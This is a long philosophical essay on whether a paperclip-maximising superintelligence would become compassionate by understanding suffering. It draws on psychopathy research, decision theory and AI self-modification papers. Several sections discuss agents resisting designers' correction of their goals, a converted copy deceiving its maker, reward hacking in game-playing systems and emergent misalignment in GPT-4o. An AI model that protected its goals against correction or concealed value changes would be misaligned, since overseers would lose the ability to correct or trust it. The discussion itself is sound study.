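Mirror-touch synaesthesia is also hard to treat as a more accurate representation of other people. According to *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* (2024), a systematic review, the condition may come from overactive touch regions in the brain, from trouble distinguishing oneself from others, or from both. Synaesthetes who report a touch that happened only to someone else are mistaken about the world. Pearce thinks putting oneself at the centre of the universe is an illusion, but feeling someone else's touch on one's own cheek is an illusion too. An agent with a complete picture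 would know what each person felt and which person felt it.

### Whether callous people plan badly

Psychopaths may still support Pearce's view, because they seem to be bad at looking after themselves. If a lack of empathy causes this, empathy might matter more to means-ends reasoning than the experiments on prediction suggested.

Robert Hare described a prisoner who had been on his way to a party when he decided to buy some beer and realised he had left his wallet at home, six or seven blocks away. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. The robbery was immoral, and it was also a very bad way to get beer, because he could have avoided a prison sentence by walking home for his wallet.

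In the 2005 paper *Moral Unreason*, the philosopher Heidi Maibom used failures of this sort to argue that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so that they often fail to do what their own goals require. This challenges the idea that they reason perfectly well and lack only the right feelings. Philosophers who follow Hume had used psychopaths to argue that morality depends on feeling, but if Maibom is right, philosophers who think it depends on reason can explain psychopaths' immorality too.

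Gary Watson (2013), in *Psychopathy and Prudential Deficits*, pointed out that psychopaths are supposed to be selfish but can be as careless about themselves as about other people. He explored the possibility that both kinds of carelessness come from an inability to value anything deeply. On this view, the man with the piece of wood did not care enough about his own future, let alone the attendant's.

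Laboratory experiments have also found that psychopathic people are often bad at learning from punishment. In 1957, the American psychologist David Lykken asked people to learn a sequence of 20 choices, each with four levers. One lever was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. The psychopathic participants learned the correct sequence about as well as the others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Lykken thought this was because they had too little fear.

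But in 1970, Frank Schmauk found that psychopathic participants did learn to avoid mistakes when the punishment was losing money. They apparently minded losing money more than being shocked. Clippy could learn from a mistake that lost it paperclips without fearing anything.

Joseph Newman and colleagues found another way to improve psychopathic people's decisions in a 1987 experiment with a card game. Players turned over one card at a time, won or lost the same small amount on each, and could stop at any time. Nine of the first ten cards won, then eight of the next ten, and so on until all of the last ten lost. A player who stopped after 40 cards would have 20 more wins than losses, but one who played all 100 would have 10 more losses than wins.

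The psychopathic players tended to keep playing for too long. But when the researchers displayed a record of previous results and made everyone wait five seconds before the next card, the psychopathic players did about as well as the others. Newman thought psychopathic people have trouble shifting attention from what they are pursuing to signs that they should stop. The delay and the record helped them notice those signs. Neither change made them more empathetic, so a lack of empathy was probably not why they had played badly.

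Shane and Groat describe both theories and note that most researchers don't think psychopaths' emotional abnormalities come with broad cognitive deficits. This makes it hard to argue that a lack of empathy damages reasoning in general.

### One deficit or several

In a 2020 essay on ethical learning, Railton used evidence about psychopaths to suggest that moral learning and general learning are linked. Dung discusses this hypothesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). People learn to respond to the relevant features of a situation, some of which are moral, such as whether an action will hurt someone. Railton thought the abilities to respond to moral and non-moral features might have a common basis. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might also respond to moral features, and its builders might be unable to remove this response without damaging the rest of its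 intelligence.

Railton's hypothesis would make Clippy less likely, though he didn't claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral. Psychopaths' imprudence is the sort of evidence that would support the hypothesis, but callousness and imprudence could occur together for several reasons. A lack of empathy might cause bad planning, or another deficit, such as what Watson describes as an inability to value things, might cause both.

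The checklist also ensures that people who count as psychopaths tend to have both problems. Eight of its items concern traits such as callousness and manipulation, and ten concern traits such as impulsivity, irresponsibility and antisocial behaviour. The first eight items can give at most 16 points, and the two items in neither group can add 4. So nobody can reach the usual threshold of 30 without at least 10 points for being impulsive, irresponsible or antisocial.

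A callous person who plans carefully may therefore never count as a psychopath. They are also less likely to be in prison, where researchers find most of their participants. Even if callousness and imprudence were unrelated in the general population, researchers who selected people this way would find the two traits together.

In Radecki and colleagues' large sample of prisoners, callous and manipulative traits were associated with less concern for others, while impulsive and antisocial traits were associated more specifically with taking other people's points of view less often. This suggests that the men's imprudence had more to do with failing to consider other perspectives than with failing to care about people.

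Some evidence does support a shared cause. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) studied about 40 people with dementia. Those with more callous and unemotional traits were less averse to harming other people and somewhat less averse to harming themselves. The second result was weaker and only just statistically significant, and most other psychopathic traits had no clear link to self-harm in the task. Still, the result fits Watson's idea that some people stop minding harm in general.

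In a 2016 experiment on people without psychopathy or dementia, Alexander Soutschek and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that helps people take another person's perspective. Participants became less generous and less willing to wait for a larger reward. This may be because people think about their future selves partly as they think about others, so an inability to look beyond their present point of view makes them both selfish and impatient.

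This is probably the best evidence from humans for Railton's view. But the experiment disrupted perspective taking, which doesn't require sharing a feeling. Someone could be very good at considering both their future self's situation and other people's, yet care only about their own.

### Doubts about the research

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued in a 2017 paper, *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, that philosophers overstate what the research on psychopathy shows. The findings on psychopaths' emotions, moral judgements and reasoning are inconsistent, yet philosophers often treat psychopaths as a well-defined group with known deficits. Extreme case histories like the petrol station robbery are memorable and make the inconsistency easy to forget, but one man's story can't show how most psychopathic people make decisions.

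Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who has worked with Jalava and Griffiths, went further in his 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked*. He argues that the evidence doesn't support the usual picture of psychopaths as people without conscience or empathy, and that the diagnosis is not scientifically sound. If he is right, this undermines both shminux's example and Railton's evidence, because both depend on psychopaths having a distinctive lack of moral feeling.

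Problems with the brain research support some of this criticism. In a 2021 review, Jalava and colleagues found that reviews of psychopaths' brain structure mentioned far fewer null results than the original studies had reported. Radecki and colleagues say that earlier findings on brain structure have often failed to replicate, partly because the samples were small. In their own much larger sample, they still found structural differences between men with high and low psychopathy scores, so these problems don't discredit the whole field. But a difference in brain structure doesn't show what someone understands, and Meffert's study had only 18 psychopathic participants.

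Shminux's argument could succeed even if psychopathy is not a real disorder, because a single person who fully understood someone's suffering and had no motive to stop it would refute the claim that understanding always motivates. But it is hard to show that anyone's understanding was complete, and neither a diagnosis nor a brain scan can do that.

### How far the evidence applies to machines

Dung replies to Railton that intelligence and goals might be linked in humans but independent in AI. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward that their designers specify. Designers can train a system to pursue almost any reward very well, including a pointless one. Some systems trained on racing video games have learned to go round in circles forever because this earned more points than finishing the race. They learned from their mistakes without a conscience or the fear that Lykken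 thought psychopaths lacked.

Dung admits that playing a video game is much easier than acting in the world. Nobody knows whether designers could use just any reward to train a system that was good at everything. If only some rewards worked, the range of goals a superintelligence could have would be narrower than Bostrom supposed. To show on these grounds that Clippy is impossible or unlikely, Dung says, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

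Language models provide some evidence that what a machine learns in one area can affect its behaviour in others too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. Railton's hypothesis makes this spread less surprising. But the model could still write code and hold a conversation, so it had picked up bad behaviour in many areas without losing its general abilities.

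The evidence from human imprudence applies even less well to Clippy. People often have to imagine their future selves vividly before they will give up something they want now. Clippy's utility function gives a paperclip made in a thousand years the same weight as one made today, so Clippy can plan for the long term without feeling for its future self.

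## Whether a new motive would change the agent's final goal

Feeling the workers' pain might give Clippy a motive to spare them, but the motive might be too weak to save them. Many people feel sorry for battery hens but still buy their eggs. The argument against the paperclip maximiser therefore ends with the further claim that the new motive would displace the goal of making paperclips.

Suppose Clippy expects 2,000 paperclips from a plan that puts a town through 10,000 hours of exhaustion, and 900 from a plan that harms nobody. If it now counts each hour of exhaustion as a loss of $w$ paperclips, the harmful plan is worth $2000 - 10000w$, so Clippy spares the town only if $w$ is above 0.11. If $w$ is 0.05, it still chooses the harmful plan.

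A little compassion would change Clippy's decisions only when its options were otherwise almost equally good. But Pearce's argument requires a large change in Clippy's final goal, whether Clippy decides to change it or learning about suffering changes it without any decision.

### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. According to the paper, the relevant question is which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always the goal of making paperclips.

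Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to that goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made this argument in 2008 and called the tendency a drive. Bostrom avoided that word because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so, and Clippy could protect its goal without feeling one either.

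Bostrom also listed situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to win other agents' trust. Clippy, for example, might make itself empathetic to get better deals. An agent might also want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or it might delete part of its goal if that part used a lot of memory but rarely affected its decisions. The last two reasons don't apply to Clippy, because its goal is short and includes no wish to be compassionate.

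Other agents may also care what an agent's goals are. In a second example from the paper about ecosystems, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser believes that its captor will melt down every paperclip on earth unless it obeys, and will spare 500 if it does, it can expect obeying to lead to more paperclips.

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström extended this reasoning in a 2020 paper, arguing that an AI whose goals other agents can partly observe may want to change those goals to bargain, make promises and threats, and resist blackmail. They thought that AIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same goals. This would be an exception to the idea that intelligence and goals vary independently, since a cleverer agent would choose its new goals more cleverly. But the argument doesn't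 favour compassion, because a rival could blackmail an agent that cared about suffering by threatening to torture someone, and the threat wouldn't work on an agent that didn't care.

In a stranger case that Bostrom mentions, an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose, as some decision theorists think it should. The agent might adopt a goal that is altruistic towards the others, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same for it. Bostrom adds that it could get the same result by acting as if it had the altruistic goal, without changing its final goal.

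In all these cases, Clippy would choose its new goal because it expected that goal to lead to the most paperclips. Nothing it had learned about suffering would have shown it that paperclips were the wrong thing to want.

The tendency to preserve a goal isn't limited to agents with unusual goals like making paperclips. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will keep its goal, which depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

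### Agents that would change their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved which agents would keep their goals. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and picks any utility function it likes for its next version.

Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at time $t$, and $\gamma$ for a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then, while a "realistic" agent judges every step by the one it has now:

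$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1} \qquad\qquad \text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t$$

An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change how it acts.

Imagine that Clippy has ten days left and makes 100 paperclips a day. That is half of what its factory could produce, so each day scores half a point out of a possible one. It can now adopt a goal that gives every possible day the full point. If it does, it will make today's paperclips and no more. Leaving out the discount for later days, the three agents see the choice like this:

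| Kind of agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that discovers a bug in the text interface through which it submits its moves. Typing a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program types the command, and in the worst case its only aim is then to survive so that nobody can change it back. A realistic program does not type the command, because it predicts that it would win fewer games afterwards.

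A hedonistic Clippy would give up paperclips for whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. This doesn't support Pearce's argument, because ending the world's suffering is one of the hardest goals to satisfy.

The earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also found that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but it assumed that agents modify themselves only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let agents choose freely between equally good options. They showed that a realistic agent's later versions would still act as well as possible by the original utility function. The agent might rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but would still choose equally good actions.

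They thought this was only partly good news. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers wanted it to learn people's values gradually, it would prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning and keep its initial values.

In their model, only the agent's own actions can change its utility function, not its observations. Pearce thinks that an agent could lose interest in paperclips simply by finding out what agony is like, but the model assumes this can't happen. So the theorem gives Clippy a reason not to *choose* compassion, but it can't show that Clippy would never acquire it without choosing to.

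### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is only about means-rationality. Once an agent abandons a goal, that goal is no longer one of its ends, so the agent can't be at fault for not pursuing it. They conclude that an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has.

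In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic simplified an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, when she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer does, so on the paper's view she is never means-irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping her goal is a necessary means to getting one.

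The paper anticipated this. It accepts that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal. The critic replies that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent later fails at something it still wants.

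For Clippy, at least, the critic seems to be right. Clippy ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, including outcomes in which it has stopped wanting paperclips. It expects fewer paperclips if it doesn't press the button, so it presses it. Several people in the discussion suspected that the paper was describing either an agent that barely looks ahead or one that judges future outcomes by the goals it will have then, like the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. Southan denied both. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict that an AI would do so, and it accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

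If Southan and co-authors are right, a Clippy that lost interest in paperclips after feeling pain would have made no mistake in its planning. This would help Pearce's argument only slightly, because Clippy would also have made no mistake by keeping its goal.

### Connecting knowledge to action

Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can rule out a paperclip maximiser relies on a builder being able to take a superintelligence's knowledge of which actions lead to how many paperclips and connect it to a motor. It is worth trying this on the least promising superintelligence available, one that knows exactly what suffering is like and works only to end it. Write $S(o)$ for the amount of suffering in outcome $o$. This agent chooses

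$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,S(o)$$

To be good at picking the action with the smallest expected suffering, $S(o)$, the compassionate agent needs very good forecasts, $P$, of what people and factories will do. It could presumably forecast the number of paperclips, $N(o)$, too, if only to stop someone from building a paperclip maximiser. Now suppose a builder copies its forecasts but uses them to pick the action with the largest expected $N(o)$. The result is a paperclip maximiser that can make every prediction the compassionate agent could.

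It might be very hard to extract the forecasts from the compassionate agent, which would have good reason to lie if it guessed what they were for. Its knowledge might also be so mixed up with its concern that no separate part of it held the forecasts. And some goal has to guide, from the start, which of the countless possible plans get examined, though a builder could direct the search towards plans that looked likely to produce paperclips. These are difficulties in building Clippy, and the orthogonality thesis claims only that such an agent is possible. To show that it isn't, Pearce's side would have to explain why only a mind that wanted to help people in pain could contain accurate forecasts about them.

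In the same formula, a model of suffering would be part of $P$. Everything Clippy learns about pain improves $P$, but it would change Clippy's final goal only if it altered $N$, and a designer can keep the two separate. Chess programs similarly work out the opponent's best move at every second move of their search, but still choose moves that help their own side.

In the 2013 thread, whowhowho asked whether Clippy could keep its valuation of paperclips "firewalled" from the rest of its mind, and thought this would be a form of doublethink. Another participant answered that firewalling isn't doublethink. Clippy could believe that humans consider it immoral, understand why, predict how they will react, and work out how their reaction will affect the number of paperclips. None of these beliefs conflicts with the others or with wanting paperclips.

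That answer is right about an agent designed this way, but it is less reassuring about one produced by training. Anthropic's researchers found that the patterns a language model uses to represent characters' emotions also affect the model's own behaviour. If Clippy's mind worked like that, studying despair might alter its motives without anyone intending it, and Clippy might not be able to predict the change.

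### The gamble on learning

This uncertainty is the best argument for Pearce's side. As whowhowho pointed out, Clippy has no oracle to tell it how a piece of knowledge will affect it, so each time it learns something it takes "a shot in the dark". It can avoid the knowledge and miss a chance to become more effective, or acquire it and risk a change in its values. I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't help Clippy choose, because it assumes that the agent's goals stay the same.

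Another participant asked whether Gandhi would read the *Necronomicon*, a fictional book of forbidden magic, if it might let him help people more effectively but would probably turn him evil. Presumably he wouldn't. whowhowho replied that this Gandhi knows what the book does to its readers, whereas Clippy doesn't know what it will find. whowhowho thought that refusing to learn would contradict Clippy's goal, because Clippy would never get better at making paperclips.

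It wouldn't be a contradiction, since Clippy could refuse to study one dangerous subject and still study metallurgy. But whowhowho was right that refusing isn't always the best plan. Suppose that Clippy will make 100 paperclips if it remains ignorant of what suffering is like. If it learns and still wants paperclips, it will make 130, and if learning converts it, it will make none. Write $c$ for the chance of conversion. Learning is the better bet if

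$$130(1-c) > 100$$

which means that $c$ must be below $3/13$, or about 23%. At a 10% risk, Clippy can expect 117 paperclips from learning, so a perfectly rational paperclip maximiser would knowingly take a one in ten chance of ceasing to be one.

The limit depends on how much Clippy stands to gain:

| Paperclips if it learns and keeps its goal | Learning pays if the chance of conversion is below |
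|---|---|
| 110 | 9% |
| 130 | 23% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

A converted Clippy might also keep making a few paperclips because people find them useful. If it made 50, the limit in the original example would rise from 23% to 37.5%.

The risks add up if Clippy has many things to learn. Suppose that each new subject raises its output by 30% and carries a separate 5% risk of conversion. Since $1.3 \times 0.95 = 1.235$, each subject raises the expected number of paperclips by 23.5%, so Clippy should study it. After ten subjects, the expected number has risen from 100 to about 825, but there is a 40% chance that Clippy no longer wants any paperclips. After 50 subjects, the chance that it still wants them is only about 8%. Clippy could therefore make it very likely that it would end up wanting something else by always maximising expected paperclips. Nobody in the thread noticed this, though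 it supports Pearce's side better than anything they did say.

This could happen only if the gains continued. If studying a subject carries a 5% risk of conversion, it has to raise output by more than about 5.3% to be worthwhile, and later discoveries may well raise it by less. Most subjects also seem unlikely to convert anyone.

It also matters what Clippy would turn into. One participant pointed out that nobody has good reason to think unstable values would drift towards anything friendly to humans, especially if they started with paperclips. Another asked whether the participant whowhowho expected humans, if they learned enough, to start caring about something unrelated to people or feelings. If learning can change any agent's goals in any direction, it can also make compassionate agents less compassionate. Pearce's argument needs the changes to lead towards compassion, so it depends on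 whether knowing what suffering is like gives an agent a motive to relieve it.

### Letting a copy learn first

Clippy may not have to take the gamble itself. It is software, so it could make a copy, isolate it from the outside world and let the copy find out what suffering is like. If the copy still wants paperclips, Clippy uses the plans it has come up with. If not, Clippy deletes it and carries on in ignorance. When the test uses up resources that would have made 5 paperclips, Clippy can expect

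$$130(1-c) + 100c - 5 = 125 - 30c$$

The table compares its options:

| Chance of conversion | Stay ignorant | Learn directly | Let a copy learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 117 | 122 |
| 20% | 100 | 104 | 119 |
| 50% | 100 | 65 | 110 |
| 80% | 100 | 26 | 101 |
| 90% | 100 | 13 | 98 |

With a copy, it can be worth learning what pain is like even at risks that would be absurd for Clippy to take itself. Clippy would also get the useful results of that knowledge without having the knowledge itself. Pearce would rightly call such a Clippy narrow, but not knowing what pain is like wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

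But a converted copy might hide the change. If it now cared about the workers, it would have a good reason to tell Clippy that nothing had happened and then recommend plans that helped the workers. Suppose Clippy would make no paperclips if it followed such advice, and the chance of conversion is 50%. The test is then better than staying ignorant only if Clippy would catch a converted copy more than 80% of the time. Clippy might manage this by reading the part of the copy's program that ranks outcomes, but it could be much harder if the copy's goals were spread throughout a trained network.

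A participant in the thread also suggested that a Clippy that expected its values to drift could first work out how to build an agent whose final goals stay fixed whatever it learns, and then put that agent in charge. The participant admitted that this wouldn't work if such an agent was impossible, as whowhowho seemed to think. No theorem shows that one is impossible, and the chess program suggests that simple versions already exist.

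### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Pearce suggested another way learning could disrupt a goal when he said that a machine that stumbled on consciousness would have made a momentous *ontological* discovery. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If its goal refers to something that a better model leaves out, the agent may no longer know what it is aiming at. For example, a sailor who wants to reach the edge of the world has this problem when he learns that the earth is round.

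de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If its makers give it a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal is no longer well defined. An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers usually want something to happen in the world outside the agent.

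He proposed translating the goal. For each state $s'$ in the new model, the agent works out the probability $\phi(s \mid s')$ that it corresponds to state $s$ in the old one. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

The agent looks for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe.

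De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, his program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

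The translation doesn't always preserve a goal this well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given that square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5, so the agent would also have wanted, less strongly, to stand on a square it hadn't known about.

Clippy's discovery is more like finding the fifth square than like losing the atoms. Its old model contained workers who moved, spoke and went on strike, and its new model adds that they feel pain. Each new situation corresponds to an old one with the same factory and the same number of paperclips, so the translated goal counts exactly what the old one did. This would be true even if Clippy concluded that steel was made of experience, because De Blanc requires the translation to depend on how the states in each model are related and not on their names.

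A participant in the thread had made a similar point without the mathematics. Learning what situations really involve can change which ones an agent works towards, but it needn't change how the agent would rank situations it knew everything about. Learning more would make Clippy give up paperclips only if they had been a rough guide to something else it wanted, in which case it would never have been a paperclip maximiser.

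Pearce's side could still point out that de Blanc claimed to have solved little. He described his method as ad hoc, and it needs far too much computation for large models. A real agent might translate its goal badly, or find several translations and have no basis for choosing between them. If "paperclip" means something that somebody intends to hold paper with, a discovery about minds and intentions might even change which pieces of bent wire Clippy counts. But Clippy would still need some further reason to start counting pain.

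### Building empathy in

Some researchers who want empathetic machines don't expect intelligence alone to make them empathetic. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, agree with Pearce on many points. They think current AI processes information without real understanding. They also think a system with self-awareness and empathy could tell good from evil and would consider people's well-being without being made to.

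But they want designers to build these capacities in. Their model is the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace from care for offspring to care for mates, relatives and larger groups. On this account, natural selection gave animals the motives to care about one another. A machine has no such history, so its designers have to supply those motives.

Zeng and colleagues also warn that understanding people's intentions and emotions well could make an AI better at deceiving and manipulating them. They therefore propose combining built-in empathy with fixed principles and real-time human oversight. Nobody has shown that this would work on a superintelligence.

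If the new motive did change the agent's final goal, the tendency of agents to keep their goals would become an advantage. An agent that wanted people not to suffer could foresee that they would suffer more if it stopped caring, so it would protect its concern for them as carefully as Clippy protects its interest in paperclips.

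## Whether rationality asks for more than good means

Pearce claims that rationality itself demands impartiality, so on his view Clippy is irrational however well it makes paperclips. This claim doesn't depend on what Clippy feels or on whether its goal changes.

### Jane, the hangover and the cow

In the 2013 thread, Pearce described two choices facing Jane, the diner from the primer on decision theory. In the first, she can get drunk tonight but will have a hangover tomorrow. Her wish to drink is vivid but fairly weak, while her wish not to be ill tomorrow is stronger but hardly noticeable tonight. Most people would call her irrational if she drinks. In the second, Jane wants a burger, but a cow has a much stronger wish not to have its throat cut. She can't feel the cow's wish at all, so she eats the burger. Pearce thinks Jane makes the same mistake both times by letting a weaker preference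 override a stronger one because she feels the weaker one more vividly.

On HedWeb, he blamed this on an egocentric illusion. Everyone sees the world from their own body and so feels at its centre, and natural selection favoured animals that acted as if they were. He contrasted Jane with Jill, who is deciding whether to raid her pension savings. Jill can't feel what she will want as a pensioner, but she knows that she won't want to be destitute, so she leaves the money alone. In a slave-owning society, Jill would free her slaves for the same reason. She can't feel their wish for freedom, but she knows it is stronger than her own wish for a comfortable life.

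GloriaSidorum replied that the drink and the burger aren't comparable. If Jane's goal is her own pleasure, eating the burger serves it, but getting drunk defeats it because the hangover takes away more pleasure than the drink provides.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose drinking gives Jane 3 units of pleasure tonight and takes away 5 tomorrow. The burger gives her 1 unit more than a veggie burger would (Pearce thinks the difference is minimal), and the cow loses 100. The table doesn't account for one cow making many burgers.

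| What the agent adds up | Drinking | Eating the burger | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's pleasure tonight | +3 | +1 | Drinks and eats the burger |
| Jane's pleasure over her whole life | −2 | +1 | Stays sober but eats the burger |
| Everyone's pleasure | −2 | −99 | Stays sober and leaves the burger |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | Doesn't mind either way |

An agent could follow any of these policies without miscalculating. Pearce therefore has to show that Jane can't consistently care only about her own life as a whole. Whatever makes it irrational for her to ignore her own future would also have to make it irrational to ignore the cow.

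### From prudence to altruism

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed this parallel in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's. Sidgwick thought it was just as fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later, since he now has neither his own future feelings nor other people's. But Sidgwick didn't conclude that egoism was irrational. He thought the difference between one person and another was real and important, and he never found an argument that settled whether reason favours one's own good or everyone's when the two conflict. If he was right, Jane could rationally eat the burger.

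In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that rationality requires more than choosing good means to one's ends. Someone who will be in Rome in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian then, so they have a reason to study it now, whether or not they feel like it. To deny this, they would have to treat the present as more real than other times. Nagel thought that people who see no reason to relieve someone else's pain make a similar mistake about persons. When a stranger stands on my foot, I not only want him to move but also think he has a reason to, which is that it hurts. I then have the same kind of reason to move when I stand on his, unless I think I am somehow more real than he is.

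Nagel's argument works well against someone who complains about a stranger's boots and ignores their own. It is weaker against someone who wants the stranger to move but doesn't claim that the stranger has any reason to. Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply to one person without applying to everyone.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raised two objections to prudent egoism, which holds that it matters who has a pleasure but not when they have it. Someone who lives for the moment can ask why the time shouldn't matter too, and an altruist can ask why the person should matter if the time doesn't. Parfit also thought that links such as memory, intention and character connect people to their future selves, and that these links usually weaken over the decades. Pearce suggested that Jane would be less biased towards herself if she fully accepted this view of personal identity.

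Parfit's argument makes prudent egoism look like an awkward compromise, but it doesn't settle what should replace it. If Jane has only weak links to the pensioner she will become, she could decide to care more about the cow, or to care less about her future self and spend her pension now.

The obvious reply to Pearce is that Jane will feel tomorrow's hangover but never the cow's pain. She will also have had the drink that caused the hangover and may feel that the evening was worth it, whereas the cow gets nothing in return. This explains why people treat prudence and kindness differently, but it hardly shows that the cow matters less. If anything, the lack of compensation makes the burger harder to defend.

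Another reply in the thread was that treating each person as a single agent isn't arbitrary, because a person can make an enforceable contract with someone else, while their Tuesday self can't make one with their Wednesday self. That is a good reason for a legal system to treat each person as a single agent. But it would be strange if a cow's agony gave nobody a reason to do anything just because cows can't make contracts.

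A Humean rejects the argument at an earlier step, by denying that Jane's drinking has to be irrational. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer a smaller good of one's own to a greater one. If Jane doesn't care tonight how she will feel tomorrow, she has made no mistake about the facts and has chosen a good way to get what she wants. Most drinkers do care and drink anyway, so a Humean can criticise them for acting against their own wishes. But Jane may have no wishes about cows that a critic could appeal to.

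One of Pearce's opponents, IlyaShpitser, took this view, saying that someone who favours some interests over others is at most a bastard. Pearce asked whether a person who steals from their own pension fund is then an even bigger bastard, or just irrational. A consistent Humean has to say that the thief may be neither, which many people will find hard to believe. But someone who thinks the thief is irrational still needs a further argument to show that disregarding a cow's interests is irrational too.

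### Following a rule without feeling anything

Nagel's and Parfit's arguments are about reasons, and an agent could in principle follow them without sharing anyone's feelings. Pearce doesn't think an impartial agent has to be tender-hearted either. On HedWeb, he described a woman who leaves ten million dollars to her cat. She is probably more naturally empathetic than the average LessWrong reader, but she doesn't do more good. He thought a "hyper-systematising rationalist" who works to reduce suffering may not be naturally compassionate at all. He also suggested that concern for all sentient creatures could just as well come from a fondness for rules as from warm feelings.

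This fits what a defender of empathy conceded earlier, that an impartial rule would lead to the same conduct. If so, even the impartial kind of rationality that Pearce admires does not require empathy. The rule may sometimes work better, because someone who relies on fellow feeling may rescue the animal in front of them and forget the thousands in a shed they have never visited.

A rule-follower does need to know how strong each preference is, and can't learn this by feeling it. Pearce himself offered one solution, which was to measure how hard animals that can't talk will work to avoid different experiences, and so compare how bad those experiences are for them. N could use this method as well as M could.

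*Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the view that true morality comes from reason alone. It holds that compassion, including its emotional part, is a key component of reasoning well about morality and staying open to moral progress, for humans and AIs alike. The essay may be right about moral progress. People who had never thought about cows would write a rule that left cows out, and an agent without compassion might have no reason to notice. But noticing that a rule is cruel is a different skill from carrying it out efficiently.

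Pearce also called Clippy a "rule-following hyper-systematiser" with a monomania for paperclips. So in his terms, the best rule-bound altruist and the paperclip maximiser can think in much the same way, though their rules are about different things.

### Whether Clippy suffers from the egocentric illusion

Pearce's charge fits Jane much better than it fits Clippy. Clippy has a God's-eye view of paperclips, since its utility function counts them without reference to "me" or "now". It gives a rival's paperclip the same weight as its own, and would melt itself down if its parts made enough extra clips.

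Pearce could answer that Clippy still puts its own preference above the stronger preferences of others. But Clippy gives no weight to anyone's preferences, including its own. If it wanted its preferences satisfied because they were its own, it would swap them for ones that were easier to satisfy. Like other agents that value goal-content integrity, it refuses, because the swap would lead to fewer paperclips.

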